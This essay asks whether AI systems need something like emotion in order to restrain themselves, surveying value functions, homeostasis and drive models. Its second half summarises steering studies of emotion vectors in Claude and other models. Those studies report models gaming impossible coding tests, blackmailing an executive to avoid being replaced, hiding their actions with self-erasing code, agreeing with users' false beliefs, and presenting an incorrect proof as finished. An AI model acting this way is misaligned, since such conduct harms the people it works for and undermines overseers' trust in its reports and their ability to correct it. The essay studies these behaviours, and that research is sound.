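Some people who build or study AI think machines need something like emotion. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, compared human emotions to a value function. In reinforcement learning, which trains machines by reward, a value function estimates how much reward the machine will get from its present position onward. A chess program might get a reward only when it wins. If it loses its queen on the twentieth move, its estimate falls at once, so it can learn from the mistake before the game ends.

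Sutskever described a man who, like Elliot, lost his emotions through brain damage. He could still solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that evolution built in the ways emotions adjust the human value function, and that emotions work in many situations because they are fairly simple.

This is a reasonable explanation of how emotion helps people get things done. But a value function in this sense estimates progress towards a reward that is already defined. Despite its name, it doesn't measure whether the reward is worth having. With a better value function, the paperclip agent would abandon unpromising factories sooner and make more paperclips. Emotions could help identify values only if they also affected what counts as a reward, as pain and pleasure presumably do in people.

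### Bodies and hunger

Damasio looks for the source of rewards in the living body, which his 2026 book treats as the reason anything is at stake for a creature. A body must keep its temperature, water and energy within limits or die, so some conditions are good or bad for it before the creature forms any opinion about them. By contrast, a chess program is not harmed when it loses a game.

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Damasio proposed building robots out of soft, easily damaged materials, with sensors to monitor their own condition. Such a robot would have to look after itself, and they thought it might develop something like feelings. They recognised that it might care only about itself, so they suggested linking its feelings to those of others.

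Damasio's view gives a plausible account of why anything matters to an animal. It explains restraint less well, because the paperclip agent also tries to survive, although only as a means to making paperclips. An agent that valued survival for its own sake might show no more restraint.

Hunger, the subject of the neuroscientist Anthony Zador's *What AI can learn from hunger* (The Transmitter, October 2026), differs from the desire for paperclips because eating satisfies it. In 2014, Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin built this into a model of learning in which an animal has a target level for each thing it needs, and the reward for eating is how much closer it gets to the target. For example, a robot could have a target battery level of 100 units and a drive whose strength is the square of the shortfall or excess.

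| Battery before charging | Drive before | Drive after adding 10 units | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1,600 | 900 | 700 |
| 90 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | −100 |

The robot stops charging when it has enough. If it has several needs, it will tend to deal with the most urgent one first, so it won't sacrifice the rest to any single need. This resembles Simon's idea of taking goals in turn, and a machine with no more feelings than a thermostat could do it.

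Having a target doesn't remove the danger, however. Bostrom points out in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a machine told to make exactly a million paperclips might never be completely sure it had counted them correctly, so it could use enormous resources checking. Sutskever noted in the same interview that human hunger is also a poor guide where food is plentiful.

### "Desperate" and "calm" in Claude

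Researchers have recently found something like emotions in a working AI system. The company Anthropic makes Claude, a language model, which is a program trained to predict text and then to act as an assistant. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 as follows:

1. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each one, in which a character felt that emotion.
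2. They fed the stories back into the model and recorded its activations, the numbers that it computes internally as it processes text.
3. For each emotion they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They also removed patterns that showed up in emotionally neutral text. The result, a direction in the space of possible activations, is an "emotion vector".
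4. They checked how strongly each vector was active in other situations. When a user reported taking larger and larger doses of a painkiller, "afraid" rose and "calm" fell.
5. They added a vector to the activations while the model was working, or subtracted it, to see whether its behaviour changed. This is called steering.

The vectors affected the model's choices. Sofroniew and colleagues had it choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people, and ranked the activities by how often it chose them. It tended to prefer activities that activated the "blissful" vector and reject those that activated the "hostile" vector. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's ranking, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it.

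The most relevant experiment for restraint used programming tasks that the model could not complete honestly. One asked for a function to add up a list of numbers in an impossibly short time. The model could pass the tests with a program that exploited a pattern in the test numbers but would fail on other lists. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failed attempt, was highest when the model considered cheating, and fell once the cheating program passed the tests.

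According to Anthropic's summary of the same title (2026), strengthening "desperate" increased cheating and strengthening "calm" reduced it. *Anthropic Found the Knob Behind You Are Absolutely Right* (2026) reports that "desperate" raised the cheating rate from about 5 per cent to about 70 per cent, and *The Method Actors* gives nearly the same figures. Accounts of the rate under "calm" vary from zero to 10 per cent.

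In another test, the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had found out that the executive responsible was having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed him in 22 per cent of runs. Goldenberg and Gross (2026) report in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that steering the model towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised this to 72 per cent, and steering it the opposite way reduced it to zero. The version Anthropic released rarely blackmails anyone.

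As Sofroniew and colleagues say, the study does not show that Claude feels anything. They say it has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behaviour modelled on those of people with an emotion. In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, the neuroscientist Nicole Rust compares this to saying that a laptop has memory, which doesn't imply that it remembers things as people do.

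These states had both good and bad effects on the model's behaviour. Weakening "nervous" made blackmail more common, as if the model hesitated less. A moderate increase in "angry" also made it more common, but after a large increase the model told the whole company about the affair, which left it nothing to threaten with. Strengthening "calm" reduced cheating but made the model more likely to agree with users' false beliefs. Even "desperate" could be useful. In a case Rust describes, it became active when the model had used up much of its computing budget, and the model then worked more efficiently.

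In Claude, emotion-like states affect restraint, and whether they strengthen or weaken it depends on the state and the situation. But Claude learned from human writing, in which desperate people take shortcuts and calm people usually don't, so its behaviour may reflect how that writing portrays people. This behaviour doesn't show whether an agent that learned in some other way would need anything like emotion to restrain itself.

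### Emotions or situations?

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross doubt that these states are even functional emotions. They think an emotion both interprets a situation and reorganises how the creature deals with it. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and it lasts until the danger has passed. They accept that Claude's vectors do some of the interpreting, but see no evidence of the reorganising, because the model computes each piece of text with the same fixed structure however active its "afraid" vector is. They don't require a body or conscious feeling, and would accept that a machine had emotions if such states produced sustained changes across its processing. By that standard, Claude also lacks the kind of emotion that Simon thought could interrupt a plan.

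*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) suggests that the vectors may represent the kind of situation the model is in, such as having few options left, rather than emotions. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a researcher who looks for desperation will find a vector that correlates with it. Strengthening the "desperate" vector made the model cheat more, but in some cases its written reasoning stayed composed and methodical, which Peiris finds odd if desperation was causing the cheating. A defender of the emotion interpretation could answer that desperate people also sometimes stay outwardly calm.

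Peiris also cites Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which strengthening positive emotions made destructive actions more common and strengthening negative ones made them less common. This does not fit well with the idea that negative states such as desperation are the dangerous ones. Strengthening "paranoia", an emotional state, had a similar effect to strengthening "perfectionist", a character trait. Peiris thinks both may have led the model to act as if the situation called for care. In another episode, the model gave up on a mathematical proof it could not complete and presented an incorrect one, while the activation of its "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors rose.

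One could test this on episodes in which the model hid what it had done, for example by using self-erasing code. Anthropic analysed these episodes with a different method, which detected concealment and strategic manipulation. If the emotion vectors stayed flat throughout, an emotion-like state probably didn't lead the model to hide its actions, and monitoring only for signs of desperation would have missed the concealment.

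Emotional language in a model's output is an even weaker guide. *AI emotions and aligned behavior* describes a test that threatened the model DeepSeek V4 Pro with unpleasant inputs if it cheated. The model's written reasoning called these inputs torture, but the threat raised its rate of cheating from 83 to 97 per cent.
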